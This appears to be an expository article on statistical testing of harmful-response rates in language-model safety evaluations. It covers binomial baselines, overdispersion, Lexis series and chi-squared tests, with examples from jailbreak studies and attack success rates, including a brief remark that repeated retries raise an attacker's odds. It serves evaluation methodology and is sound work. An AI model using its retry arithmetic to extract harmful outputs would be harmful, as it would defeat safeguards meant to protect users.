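# Testing whether harmful-response rates differ across prompts: binomial null models and overdispersion

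## Counting harmful responses prompt by prompt

To test the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, developers and outside researchers mostly send a model requests it should refuse, such as for help with a phishing website, and count how often it complies. They usually report the result as one percentage. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely on a pass-or-fail proportion as their main or only measure, typically with no confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data).

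That percentage pools many prompts, and a model may answer some of them far more readily than others. The counts would differ between prompts even if the underlying rates did not, because a model given the same prompt twice can refuse once and comply once. To separate real differences from chance, researchers usually calculate how much the counts would vary if every prompt had the same rate, then compare that with how much they do vary.

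### From a prompt to a count

A language model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Small early differences can lead to opposite responses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, collected up to 25 responses to each of 1,946 prompts from four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. On some prompts, a model reliably refused after one chain of thought and reliably complied after another. In one case, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 (on a scale from 0 to 1) over 15 reruns each.

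Responses to the same prompt often differ between runs even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models and collected 20 responses per prompt from each, five of them at temperature zero. Those five were identical word for word on 73.4% of the prompts for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but on only 17.6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, probably because of tiny rounding differences in graphics processors' arithmetic.

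A judge then labels each response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 if the response meets the criteria for harm and 0 if it doesn't. The judge can be a person, a keyword search or another language model, and this choice can greatly change the count. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried one family of attacks in 150 combinations of request and model. A keyword judge, which counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, found 144 successes (96.0%), while a language-model judge found 4 (2.7%).

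Even a careful judge has to reduce degrees of harmfulness to two values. Larsen's judge used three labels, and on Llama 3.1 8B it marked 83.1% of responses as refusals, 10.9% as partial compliance and 5.9% as full compliance. The harmful-response rate is 16.8% if partial compliance counts as harmful and 5.9% if it doesn't. The rate therefore always depends on the judge and the rule for counting its labels. Judges also make mistakes, which can distort a comparison between prompts.

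An evaluation collects n responses to each of K prompts. Each response, together with its label, is a trial, and the count y_i is the number of harmful responses among the n trials of prompt i. The harmful-response rate θ_i is the share of harmful responses that prompt i would yield if sampling continued forever under the same settings. The average of the θ_i over all K prompts is p.

An evaluator observes y_i/n, not θ_i. Yu and colleagues recommend calling the benchmark figure an "observed frequency" so that readers don't mistake it for a probability. θ_i also depends on more than the prompt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same set-up of K requests, each with a fixed success probability, and every attempt reruns the whole chain of attacker, model and judge. Changing the model, the temperature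 or the judge may change every θ_i.

Harmful responses can also be counted for units other than prompts. On AI character platforms, where users chat with personas that other users have created, the natural unit is the character. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, put 50 questions to each character and had a judge model rate the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 and above counting as unsafe. A character with 30 unsafe answers gets an "unsafety score" of 0.6, which is y_i/n with n = 50. The 50 trials are 50 different questions, so a character's θ_i averages over questions as well as over the randomness of sampling.

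In research on jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, the headline number is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the judge finds that the model complied. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this is a fraction of requests, not of responses. With one response per request, the ASR is an estimate of p. The distinction matters when each request gets several attempts and one success is enough (ASR@N, for N attempts). They sent 50 unmodified requests 100 times each to Llama 2 7B, and the ASR@100 under their language-model judge was 50%. As few as 25 harmful responses out of 5,000 could have produced that figure.

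### What one overall rate hides

If an evaluation has 100 prompts with 20 responses to each, and the judge labels 300 of the 2,000 responses harmful, the overall rate is 15%. The same total could arise if every prompt has a rate of 15% and contributes about 3 harmful responses, or if 15 prompts produce a harmful response every time and the other 85 never do.

With one response per prompt, an evaluation gives about 15 harmful responses out of 100 whether every prompt has a 15% chance of producing one or 15 prompts always do and the other 85 never do. A second run would distinguish the two cases. If all the rates are equal, only about 2 of the 15 prompts that failed the first time will fail again, along with a dozen or so new ones. If 15 prompts account for all the harm, the same 15 will fail again. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes how, in jailbreak research, an attack success rate (ASR)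 can drop sharply as the number of successes required on each prompt rises from one to ten, because prompts on which the attack succeeded by luck no longer count.

Real evaluations tend to lie somewhere between the extremes. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), one configuration of the model Mistral-Large complied with 35.0% of 300 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. By category the figure ran from 4.0% for harassment (1 request of 25) to 72.3% for misinformation (47 of 65). Those are differences between topics. Larsen has repeated responses to single prompts, and they show a mixture: on Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of the 876 prompts got the same label all 20 times, and the rest wavered. (The 20 responses come from four temperatures, so they aren't repeats under identical conditions, and some of the wavering may reflect the settings.)

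The average can even stay the same while the rates for individual prompts change. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled two Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful prompts under 49 configurations of the sampling settings, with 49 responses per prompt in each configuration. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 in all but the highest-temperature configurations. But as temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to yield a harmful response, while others went from a practically zero chance of yielding one to a small but real chance.

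A developer who wants to fix the model needs to know which case applies. If 15 prompts produce all the harmful responses, the developer can read them, and if they share a topic, more training on that topic may help. If every prompt has the same 15% rate, the prompts that failed in the last run failed by chance, and patching them one by one won't fix the problem. An auditor needs to know whether the 15% rate would hold on other prompts. When the harm is concentrated, the overall rate depends on how many bad prompts the test set happens to contain, and another 100 prompts from the same source could easily contain 10 or 20. The auditor's sample size for this purpose is therefore the 100 prompts, not the 2,000 responses. An attacker needs to know whether retrying helps. At 15% on every prompt, 20 tries at any request give a 96% chance of at least one harmful response. When the harm is concentrated,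 retrying is useless because the result depends only on the request.

### How far counts stray by chance

It is tempting to settle the matter by looking at the counts. One prompt gave no harmful responses out of 20 and another gave 6, so the second must be worse: 0% against 30%. But a prompt with a true rate of 15% gives 3 harmful responses on average, and any single batch of 20 can land well away from 3. If all 100 prompts have a true rate of exactly 15%, and no trial influences another, the counts should look roughly like this:

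| Harmful responses out of 20 | Expected number of prompts (of 100) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 24.3 |
| 4 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 4.5 |
| 7 or more | 2.2 |

These figures come from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries with the same chance of success each time. About 98% of prompts will show 0 to 6 harmful responses, but with 100 prompts, the chance that at least one shows 7 or more is 89%. An evaluator who publishes the "most dangerous prompt" from this test will therefore very likely name one with an observed harmful-response rate of 35% or higher, even though all the prompts are equally dangerous.

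Two of the unstable prompts that Larsen gives as examples, both requests for copyrighted text, drew full compliance in 7 (35%) and 3 (15%) of their 20 responses. If both prompts had a true rate of 25%, their observed rates would still differ by at least that much about one time in five. Collecting more responses per prompt reduces this scatter, but slowly. With 200 responses at a true rate of 15%, most observed rates still range from 10% to 20%.

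### The vocabulary of a test

A hypothesis test judges the counts by a rule rather than by eye. It starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement of what "nothing is going on" would mean. In the simplest example, there is one prompt, and the null hypothesis is that its true rate of harmful responses is 15%. The test statistic is a single number that measures how far the data depart from the null hypothesis. Here it can be the count of harmful responses, since the test is looking for counts that are higher than a 15% rate would explain.

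The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. For 7 harmful responses out of 20, it is 0.022. The p-value is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A result is significant at the 5% level when its p-value is 0.05 or less, and the tester then rejects the null hypothesis. A tester who follows this rule will reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

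Power is the probability that a test rejects a false null hypothesis, and it depends on how far the true rate is from the null rate. With 20 responses, the 5% rule rejects a null rate of 15% when 7 or more responses are harmful. A prompt with a true rate of 50% produces at least 7 harmful responses 94% of the time, but a prompt with a true rate of 30%, twice the null rate, does so only 39% of the time. A test may therefore fail to reject a false null hypothesis simply because there were too few responses.

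Running this test separately on 100 prompts would produce about two false alarms even if every prompt had a rate of 15%. To test whether the prompts differ at all, it is better to combine the K counts into one test statistic, with the null hypothesis that all K prompts share a single rate. Every prompt adds some chance deviation to that statistic, so the threshold for a large value depends on the number of prompts. That threshold is set using the degrees of freedom, which are the number of counts that can still vary once the quantities estimated from the same data are fixed. If 100 prompts produced 300 harmful responses in total, any 99 of the counts determine the last one, which leaves 99 degrees of freedom.

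A combined statistic can detect overdispersion, meaning counts that vary more from prompt to prompt than chance would produce under a shared rate. (Underdispersion is the opposite, with counts that vary less than chance would produce.) Differences between the θ_i cause overdispersion because they push some counts down and others up. When 85 prompts show 0 harmful responses and 15 show 20, the differences are obvious without a test. Milder differences are harder to see. Suppose half of the 100 prompts have a true rate of 10% and the other half 20%, so that the average is still 15%. Compared with a shared rate of 15%, the expected number of prompts with no harmful responses rises from about 4 to about 7, and the expected number with 7 or more rises from about 2 to between 4 and 5.

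## Why the binomial distribution is the baseline

The expected counts for 100 equally dangerous prompts came from the binomial distribution, which applies when three conditions hold: the evaluator fixes the number of trials n in advance, every trial has the same probability p of a harmful response, and the outcome of one trial doesn't change the probability for any other.

Take three trials. The chance that the first response is harmful and the next two are not is p(1−p)(1−p), because independent probabilities multiply. The harmful response could equally well come second or third, so the chance of exactly one harmful response is 3p(1−p)². For any n, the same reasoning gives

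P(y) = C(n, y) p^y (1−p)^(n−y)

where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose which y of the n trials are the harmful ones. With 20 trials at a rate of 15%, three harmful responses can fall in 1,140 different orders, and each order has a probability of 0.000213. Multiplying the two gives 24.3%, which is why about 24 of the 100 prompts should show exactly three.

Many tests use only the spread of the counts, not the full list of probabilities. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A single trial scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p and its variance is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p). Variances of independent trials add, so the count over n trials has variance np(1−p). For 20 trials with p = 0.15, the variance is 2.55 and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.6 responses.

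The evaluator does not need to know p beforehand to use this baseline. Yule (1927), in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, points out that loaded dice can obey the same variance formula as fair ones, as long as p is the long-run frequency for the dice being thrown. The null hypothesis for a set of prompts can therefore leave the shared rate unspecified, and the evaluator can estimate it from the counts.

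### What fresh sampling guarantees

An evaluator who samples fresh responses to one prompt from an unchanged model meets the three conditions with almost no extra effort. She picks n before she starts. If she instead stopped at the first harmful response, as an attacker would, the number of trials would depend on the outcomes and the count would no longer be binomial. The prompt, model, settings and judge stay the same, so the probability of a harmful response does too. Each response comes from a new conversation with new random draws, so earlier responses don't affect it.

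Each trial is a whole response, so dependence between the tokens within a response doesn't matter. The binomial also still holds with an unreliable judge if its errors are independent from one response to the next, because each trial is still a yes/no event with a fixed probability, and the errors only change that probability. A perfectly repeatable model fits too, since θ_i is then 0 or 1 and the count is always 0 or always n, which is a binomial with no variance.

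The guarantee lapses if the provider updates the model halfway through or the software returns a stored response instead of a new one.

### Binomial at its own rate, or at a shared rate

Because each response is sampled afresh, the number of harmful responses to prompt i, y_i, follows Binomial(n, θ_i), where θ_i is that prompt's harmful-response rate. This holds whether or not different prompts have the same rate. The binomial null adds the assumption that θ_1, …, θ_K all equal a common rate p. A test of equal rates assumes that each prompt's count is binomial and checks only whether the prompts share a rate.

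Each prompt's count can be binomial even when the counts across prompts don't follow a single binomial. In the evaluation where 15 prompts always produce a harmful response and 85 never do, each of the 100 counts is binomial, with a rate of either 1 or 0. But a histogram of the counts has one spike at 0 and another at 20, and looks nothing like a binomial with p = 0.15. A histogram that doesn't fit a binomial is therefore not evidence that the responses to any single prompt depended on one another.

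*Pooling overdispersed binomial data to estimate event rate* (Young-Xu and Chan, 2008) uses a two-stage model for side effects in drug studies. Each study's rate is drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and the number of patients affected follows a binomial distribution with that rate. If all studies have the same rate, the model reduces to the binomial null.

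### How unequal rates spread the counts

How much extra variance do unequal rates produce? Pick one of the prompts at random and sample n responses to it. The law of total variance splits the variance of the count into two parts: the average variance around each prompt's own mean, and the variance of those means. A prompt with rate θ has a mean of nθ and a variance of nθ(1−θ), so

Var(y) = E[nθ(1−θ)] + Var(nθ)

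where E stands for the average over prompts. The average of θ is p and the average of θ² is p² + Var(θ), so the within-prompt part is np(1−p) − n Var(θ). The part for the means is n² Var(θ). Together they give

Var(y) = np(1−p) + n(n−1) Var(θ)

which is also the expression in Weisstein, in *Lexis Trials*. If we divide Var(θ) by p(1−p) and call the result ρ, the formula becomes

Var(y) = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ], with ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1−p))

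The bracketed term is the dispersion factor φ, the ratio of the actual variance to the binomial variance. If all rates are equal, ρ is 0 and φ is 1. If every prompt either always or never yields a harmful response, ρ is 1 and φ equals n. The 15 bad prompts and 85 good ones are an example of this second case, and their counts have a variance of 51 instead of the binomial value of 2.55.

The quantity ρ is also the intraclass correlation, the correlation between two trials of the same prompt. Fresh responses to a prompt are independent once you know which prompt it is. But if a prompt is picked at random and you know only that its first response was harmful, it is probably one of the worse prompts, so its second response is more likely to be harmful too. When half the prompts have a rate of 10% and half 20%, a random response is harmful 15% of the time, but after one harmful response the chance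 that the next response to the same prompt is harmful is 16.7%. Yule likewise notes that drawing samples from different records creates positive correlation even when the events are quite independent of one another.

Yule reaches the formula by that route, without mentioning varying rates. The variance of a sum of n trials is the sum of their n individual variances, each p(1−p), plus a contribution from each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs of trials. If r is the average correlation within these pairs, Yule gets np(1−p)[1 + r(n−1)]. Here r can be negative, which would make the variance smaller than binomial. The ρ that comes from differences between prompts can't be negative, because it is a variance divided by a positive number. So if each prompt's count is binomial at its own rate, unequal rates can only increase the variance.

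The factor n−1 makes the number of responses per prompt very important. Here are the figures for the example with half the prompts at 10% and half at 20%, where ρ is just under 0.02:

| Responses per prompt (n) | Binomial variance | Actual variance | Dispersion factor φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.255 | 0.26 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 2.55 | 3.5 | 1.37 |
| 50 | 6.375 | 12.5 | 1.96 |
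| 200 | 25.5 | 125 | 4.90 |

The rates differ across prompts by the same amount in the top and bottom rows. A dispersion factor is therefore of little use for judging how much the rates differ unless you also know n.

Yule's table of deaths in childbirth in England and Wales, by registration district for 1881–90, gives an extreme real example. In the largest districts, with 50,000 to 90,000 births each, about 4.6 mothers died per 1,000 births. Chance alone would have given the district rates a standard deviation of 0.26 per 1,000, but the actual standard deviation was 0.87. The dispersion factor was therefore about 11, even though the intraclass correlation was only about 0.00015.

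Young-Xu and Chan print the wrong variance for the count. They give nμ(1−μ)γ, where μ is the average rate and γ is the intraclass correlation. Since γ is below 1, this would make overdispersed counts vary less than binomial ones. Their formula for the variance of the rates, μ(1−μ)γ, is right, but the variance of the count should be nμ(1−μ)[1 + (n−1)γ]. In their example of 41 groups of patients taking the antifungal drug terbinafine, an average of 3.4% stopped because of side effects, and γ is about 0.027. For a group of 100 patients, the binomial variance is 3.3, the printed formula gives 0.09 and the correct one gives 12.2.

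### One response per prompt shows nothing

With n = 1 the extra term disappears, however different the prompts are. A mixture of yes/no trials is still a yes/no trial, fully described by its overall probability, so a single run couldn't separate 15 prompts that always fail from 100 prompts with a 15% rate.

Many safety benchmarks collect only one response per prompt. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) uses the binomial to show how imprecise the results from a typical jailbreak dataset are. If an attack on a deterministic model succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the estimated success rate of 50% has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. Because the model is deterministic, each prompt's success rate is either 0% or 100%, so the rates are as unequal as they can be. The binomial is still correct, provided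 the 150 prompts are a random draw from the prompts the evaluator cares about.

Beyer and colleagues add that random sampling of responses introduces additional noise. This noise makes two runs on the same 150 prompts come out differently, but it doesn't widen the interval for new prompts if the overall success rate stays at 50%. A yes/no trial with a 50% chance of success has a variance of 0.25, whether the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompt, the model's sampling or both.

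With one response per prompt, a good binomial fit is not evidence that the prompts have the same harmful-response rate. An evaluator can still group the prompts by topic and compare the topics, as with Mistral-Large's compliance rates on harassment and misinformation requests. Each topic then has many trials, but this comparison does not show differences between prompts on the same topic.

### Bernoulli, Poisson and Lexis series

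Statisticians met the same problem in the nineteenth century with births and deaths. Wilhelm Lexis, a German statistician and economist, wanted to know whether proportions such as the share of boys among newborns varied between years or regions only by chance. Earlier writers such as Adolphe Quetelet had simply asserted that the underlying probabilities were stable, according to Heiss's *Lexis, Wilhelm*. Lexis compared the actual spread of the proportions with the spread expected by chance, and concluded that the underlying probability is seldom, if ever, constant in social data.

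He distinguished three outcomes, which the statistician C. V. L. Charlier later named after Bernoulli, Poisson and Lexis. In a Bernoulli series, every trial has the same probability. *The Lexis Theory* (Rietz, 2013) defines a Poisson series as one in which the probability changes from trial to trial within a set, but every set contains the same collection of probabilities. (This isn't the Poisson distribution used for counts of rare events.) In a Lexis series, the probability is constant within a set but differs between sets.

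| Series | Example in a safety evaluation | Variance of the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | Every prompt has the same rate | np(1−p) |
| Poisson | Identical characters answer one shared list of easy and hard questions | np(1−p) − nσ², where σ² is the variance of the rates across the questions |
| Lexis | Each prompt has its own rate and gets n fresh responses | np(1−p) + n(n−1) Var(θ) |

Lexis called the excess variance of a Lexis series "supernormal" and the reduced variance of a Poisson series "subnormal". These are now called overdispersion and underdispersion.

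Yule arrives at the same patterns by splitting the condition of a common rate in two. The chance must be the same for every sample and for every individual within a sample. Death rates that differ between healthy and unhealthy districts violate the first condition. A mix of men and women, or of young and old, violates the second, even if every district has the same mix. Infectious disease violates the separate condition of independence, because one person's illness makes others more likely to fall ill.

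A Poisson series arises in AI evaluation whenever every model or character gets the same questionnaire, or when someone reruns a benchmark with one response per prompt and treats each run as a unit. If the same 15 of 100 prompts always produce harmful responses and the other 85 never do, every run has exactly 15 harmful responses, whereas under a binomial model the total would vary with a standard deviation of 3.6. Heiss calls the Poisson series much less realistic than the other two and treats it mainly as a formal complement to them. That may be fair for births and deaths, where nobody arranges for each region to contain the same set of probabilities.

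### When every character answers the same questions

Suppose a platform has 100 characters that are identical except for their names, and each answers the same 50 questions once. Each character gives a harmful answer with probability 0.9 on 25 of the questions and with probability 0.1 on the other 25. The average rate is 0.5, so the binomial variance is 50 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5.

The actual variance is much smaller. Each of the 50 questions contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whether its rate is 0.9 or 0.1, for a total of 4.5. The general formula gives the same result. Each question's rate is 0.4 away from the average, so σ² is 0.16 and the variance is 12.5 − 50 × 0.16 = 4.5. The dispersion factor is 4.5 / 12.5 = 0.36. Most characters will have between 21 and 29 harmful answers, compared with about 18 to 32 under a binomial.

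The counts vary less than the binomial predicts because every character faces exactly 25 dangerous questions, and a question that nearly always or nearly never produces harm adds little variance to the count. Yule gives the limiting case, in which half the trials have probability 0 and the other half probability 1, so the variance is zero. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance is two-thirds of the binomial variance.

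Yule thought the effect would be much smaller in most practical cases, such as mortality. In a population with an average death rate of 18 per 1,000, the differences between age groups lower the standard deviation by only about 2%. But death rates are all close to zero, which keeps σ² small relative to p(1−p). Harmful-response rates can range from 0 to 1 within one question list, so a safety evaluation may be much closer to Yule's extreme cases.

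The binomial is the wrong null hypothesis for these counts because identical characters don't produce binomial counts here. A test for any departure from the binomial could therefore reject even if the characters are all the same, while a test for overdispersion alone can miss real differences. For example, if half of the characters are safer than the rest by the same margin on every question, the variance rises above 4.5, its value for identical characters. When the average rates are 44.3% in one half and 55.7% in the other, the variance is 12.5, the same as under the binomial null, even though the rates differ by more than 11 percentage points.

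Some researchers had inferred from a binomial distribution of boys and girls across families that the probability of a boy is the same within and between families. James (2009), in *Variation of the Probability of a Male Birth Within and between Sibships*, objects that Poisson variation within families and Lexis variation between them can offset each other and leave a binomial distribution. He argues that the two come close to doing so in human births.

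Yule is similarly cautious about what a variance can prove. Variance above the binomial value may mean that the chances differ between samples, or that events within a sample are positively correlated. Variance below it may come from chances that vary within each sample, or from negative correlation. Even if the variance matches the binomial value, we can only conjecture that all the conditions hold, because two departures may cancel out.

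### Why random question lists repair the baseline

Giving each character its own random list of questions solves this problem. Suppose the evaluator draws a question at random from a large pool before every trial, with repeats allowed. Both the question and the character's answer are random, but each trial is still a single yes/no event, and the probability of a yes is the character's average rate over the pool. The trials are independent and all have this same probability, so the count is exactly binomial even if the rate differs between questions. This is the same mixture argument that explains why differences between prompts can't be detected with one response each.

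In practice an evaluator wouldn't put the same question on a list twice, and this leaves a small trace. If one question on the list is more dangerous than average, the questions left in the pool are on average slightly safer. In a pool of N questions, a question whose rate lies d above the average leaves the other N−1 with an average of d/(N−1) below it. Two trials on the same list are therefore slightly negatively correlated, and the variance becomes

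Var(y) = np(1−p)[1 − ((n−1)/(N−1)) × σ²/(p(1−p))]

where σ² is now the variance of the rates across the pool. Since σ² can't exceed p(1−p), the shortfall is at most (n−1)/(N−1). Yule derives that maximum for black and white balls in a bag, where the colour of each ball leaves nothing to chance once it has come out. Drawing half the balls from a very large bag cuts the variance roughly in half.

The fixed list turns out to be a special case of this formula. If the pool has only 50 questions and every list has 50, then N equals n and everyone answers the same questions. For a pool in which half the questions have a rate of 0.9 and half 0.1, the variance of a 50-question count approaches the binomial 12.5 as the pool grows:

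| Questions in the pool (N) | Variance of the count |
|---|---|
| 50 (the same list for everyone) | 4.5 |
| 100 | 8.5 |
| 500 | 11.7 |
| 5,000 | 12.4 |

The last row has the dimensions of the character-platform study, in which Wei and colleagues randomly divided 5,000 questions into 100 lists of 50 and gave each character one list. They state that characters with identical safety performance should have binomially distributed scores. This is a good approximation because the lists were random, but it would generally be false if every character had answered the same 50 questions. The variance of any one character's count falls short of the binomial variance by at most 49/4,999, or just under 1%. Because the 100 lists use up the whole pool, a more dangerous list for one character leaves safer questions for the others. This spreads the counts slightly further apart and cancels nearly all of the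 shortfall.

The lists have to be random for this to work. If topics differ in how often they produce harm, giving every character the same number of questions from each topic brings back part of the underdispersion, because every list then has the same mix of dangerous and safe topics. Yule warns of the same effect in samples that always take one person from district A, another from district B and so on. Giving different characters different topics would be worse, because differences between topics would look like differences between characters.

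Random lists can also show a gap less clearly than a fixed list. In the example with average rates of 44.3% and 55.7%, lists from a pool of 5,000 questions raise the variance to about 20.4, which is 1.6 times the binomial value, so the gap is no longer hidden. The fixed list shows the same gap more clearly because no character gets a harder set of questions by luck, but only if the evaluator replaces the binomial baseline with the correct variance for identical characters. She can estimate that variance from the share of characters that failed each question. Here it is 4.5, and the observed variance of 12.5 is 2.8 times as large.

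## Chi-squared tests of equal rates

A tester must know how much the spread varies when all the rates are equal to decide whether the excess spread that Lexis looked for is too large for chance. The chi-squared distribution describes this variation, and *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (Fisher, 1925) credits the distribution's discovery with completing Lexis's method.

The test dates from 1900 and the English statistician Karl Pearson. The tester sorts observations into classes, works out the number E to expect in each class under the null hypothesis, and compares it with the observed number O:

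X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The sum runs over all classes, and a large X² is evidence against the null hypothesis.

Evaluators can apply this formula to harmful-response counts in two ways, both called a "chi-squared test". On the same data, one test can reject the null hypothesis when the other does not. The homogeneity test sorts responses into two classes per prompt, harmful and harmless. The histogram goodness-of-fit test sorts prompts by their number of harmful responses (zero, one, and so on). With 100 prompts and 20 responses each, the homogeneity test has 2,000 responses in 200 classes, while the histogram test has only 100 prompts in perhaps six classes.

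### The homogeneity test

If all prompts share one rate, the natural estimate of it is the pooled rate p̂, the total number of harmful responses divided by the total number of responses. Each prompt should then have about np̂ harmful responses and n(1−p̂) harmless ones. A prompt with two harmful responses too many has two harmless ones too few, so the same squared deviation appears in both of its classes, divided by np̂ in one and by n(1−p̂) in the other. Adding the two fractions gives one term per prompt:

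X² = Σ (y_i − np̂)² / (np̂(1−p̂))

The denominator is the binomial variance with p̂ in place of p. Each term is therefore the squared distance of a prompt's count from its expected value, measured in standard deviations.

The sum of the squares of K independent standard normal variables (bell-curve variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom. If n is large enough, binomial counts are close to normal, so X² roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. It has K−1 degrees of freedom instead of K because p̂ is estimated from the same counts. Since the mean of a chi-squared variable equals its degrees of freedom, X² should be near K−1 if the rates are equal, and X²/(K−1) estimates the dispersion factor φ.

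If each prompt has only one response, the data can't reveal differences between prompts, and X² always equals K, the number of prompts. For 100 prompts, X² is 100 whether 15 or 40 of them produce a harmful response.

### Ten prompts, worked in full

Suppose an evaluator sends each of ten prompts to a model 20 times and gets 30 harmful responses out of 200. The pooled rate p̂ is 0.15, the expected count is 3 per prompt, and the binomial variance is 20 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 2.55.

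| Prompt | Harmful responses out of 20 | Deviation from 3 | Squared deviation | Contribution to X² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 | 36 | 14.1 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | −3 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Total | 30 | 0 | 60 | 23.5 |

The test statistic is X² = 60/2.55 = 23.5, with 9 degrees of freedom. If the rates were equal, a value above 16.9 would occur 5% of the time, and a value of 23.5 or more about 0.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.005). The evaluator therefore rejects the hypothesis of equal rates. The estimated dispersion factor is 23.5/9, or about 2.6.

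Prompt 6 contributes 14.1 of the 23.5. Without it, the other nine prompts have 21 harmful responses out of 180, a pooled rate of 11.7%. X² falls to 9.7 on 8 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.29. One prompt carried the result. (The 0.29 is only a rough guide, because dropping the most extreme prompt after seeing the counts makes any set look more uniform.)

An expected count of 3 is lower than many textbooks allow. Gurvich and Naumova (2025), in *Critical issues with the Pearson's chi-square test*, list an expected count of at least 5 in every class among the test's usual assumptions, but add that neither this rule nor the stricter rule of 10 seems to have a mathematical justification. An evaluator who doubts the approximation can instead randomly reassign the 30 harmful labels among the 200 responses, recalculate X², and repeat this thousands of times to see how often X² is at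 least 23.5. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), a study of 1,250 pairs of prompts and model responses, uses permutation tests of this kind for sparse tables. In the ten-prompt example, a standard small-sample correction to the chi-squared approximation changes the p-value only from 0.005 to about 0.004, but the approximation can be much less accurate when harmful responses are rare.

Statistical software usually offers the homogeneity test as a "test of independence" for a table with one row per prompt and two columns, harmful and harmless. Fisher notes that the two tests are mathematically identical.

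### The G test and unequal numbers of responses

An alternative statistic compares how well two descriptions fit the counts. In one, all ten prompts share the rate of 15%. In the other, each prompt has its own rate, equal to its observed share of harmful responses. The second description makes the ten observed counts about 117,000 times as probable as the first. Ten separate rates always fit at least as well as one, so the ratio needs a yardstick. Twice its natural logarithm, known as G or the likelihood-ratio statistic, roughly follows the same chi-squared distribution with K−1 degrees of freedom:

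G = 2 Σ [ y_i ln(y_i/(np̂)) + (n−y_i) ln((n−y_i)/(n(1−p̂))) ]

For the ten prompts, G is 23.3 and the p-value is again about 0.005. Klein and Linton (2013), in *On a Comparison of Tests of Homogeneity of Binomial Proportions*, note that if the rates are equal, the difference between the two statistics shrinks towards zero as the number of trials per group grows.

Prompt 8 had no harmful responses, so its first term contains the logarithm of 0, which is undefined. Klein and Linton left G out of their simulations because sparse data make such zeros likely. But y ln(y) approaches 0 as y approaches 0, so one can set the term to 0, as in the calculation of 23.3 above.

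Prompts don't always have the same number of responses. Some requests may time out, or the judge may fail to return a label. Park (2017), in *Testing homogeneity of proportions from sparse binomial data*, gives the general form of the statistic:

X² = Σ (y_i − n_i p̂)² / (n_i p̂(1−p̂))

Here n_i is the number of responses to prompt i, and p̂ is still the total number of harmful responses divided by the total number of responses. Averaging the prompts' separate percentages instead would give a prompt with 5 responses as much weight as one with 50. The degrees of freedom remain K−1. A given percentage adds more to X² when it is based on more responses. If the pooled rate is 15%, a prompt with 4 harmful responses out of 10 adds 4.9, while one with 16 out of 40 adds 19.6.

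Fisher applied the method to 33 families of a small crustacean, Gammarus, in which 2,565 animals had black eyes and 772 had red. X² was 35.6 on 32 degrees of freedom, which is unremarkable, so the families were consistent with a single ratio. But that ratio was clearly not the 3:1 of simple Mendelian inheritance. The homogeneity test does not check whether the shared rate exceeds an acceptable limit, so a model can pass it with a harmful-response rate of 2% or 60% on every prompt.

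### The histogram test

For the histogram test, an evaluator counts how many prompts produced each number of harmful responses. She then calculates how many prompts to expect at each number under a binomial distribution with rate p̂, as in the earlier table for 100 equally dangerous prompts, and applies Pearson's formula to the observed and expected counts. Wei and colleagues used this test on the unsafety scores of chatbot characters.

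Some of the expected numbers are usually too small, such as those in the first and last rows of the earlier table. Fisher recommends pooling neighbouring classes until each has an expected number of at least 5. For that table, this gives six classes: 0–1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and 6 or more.

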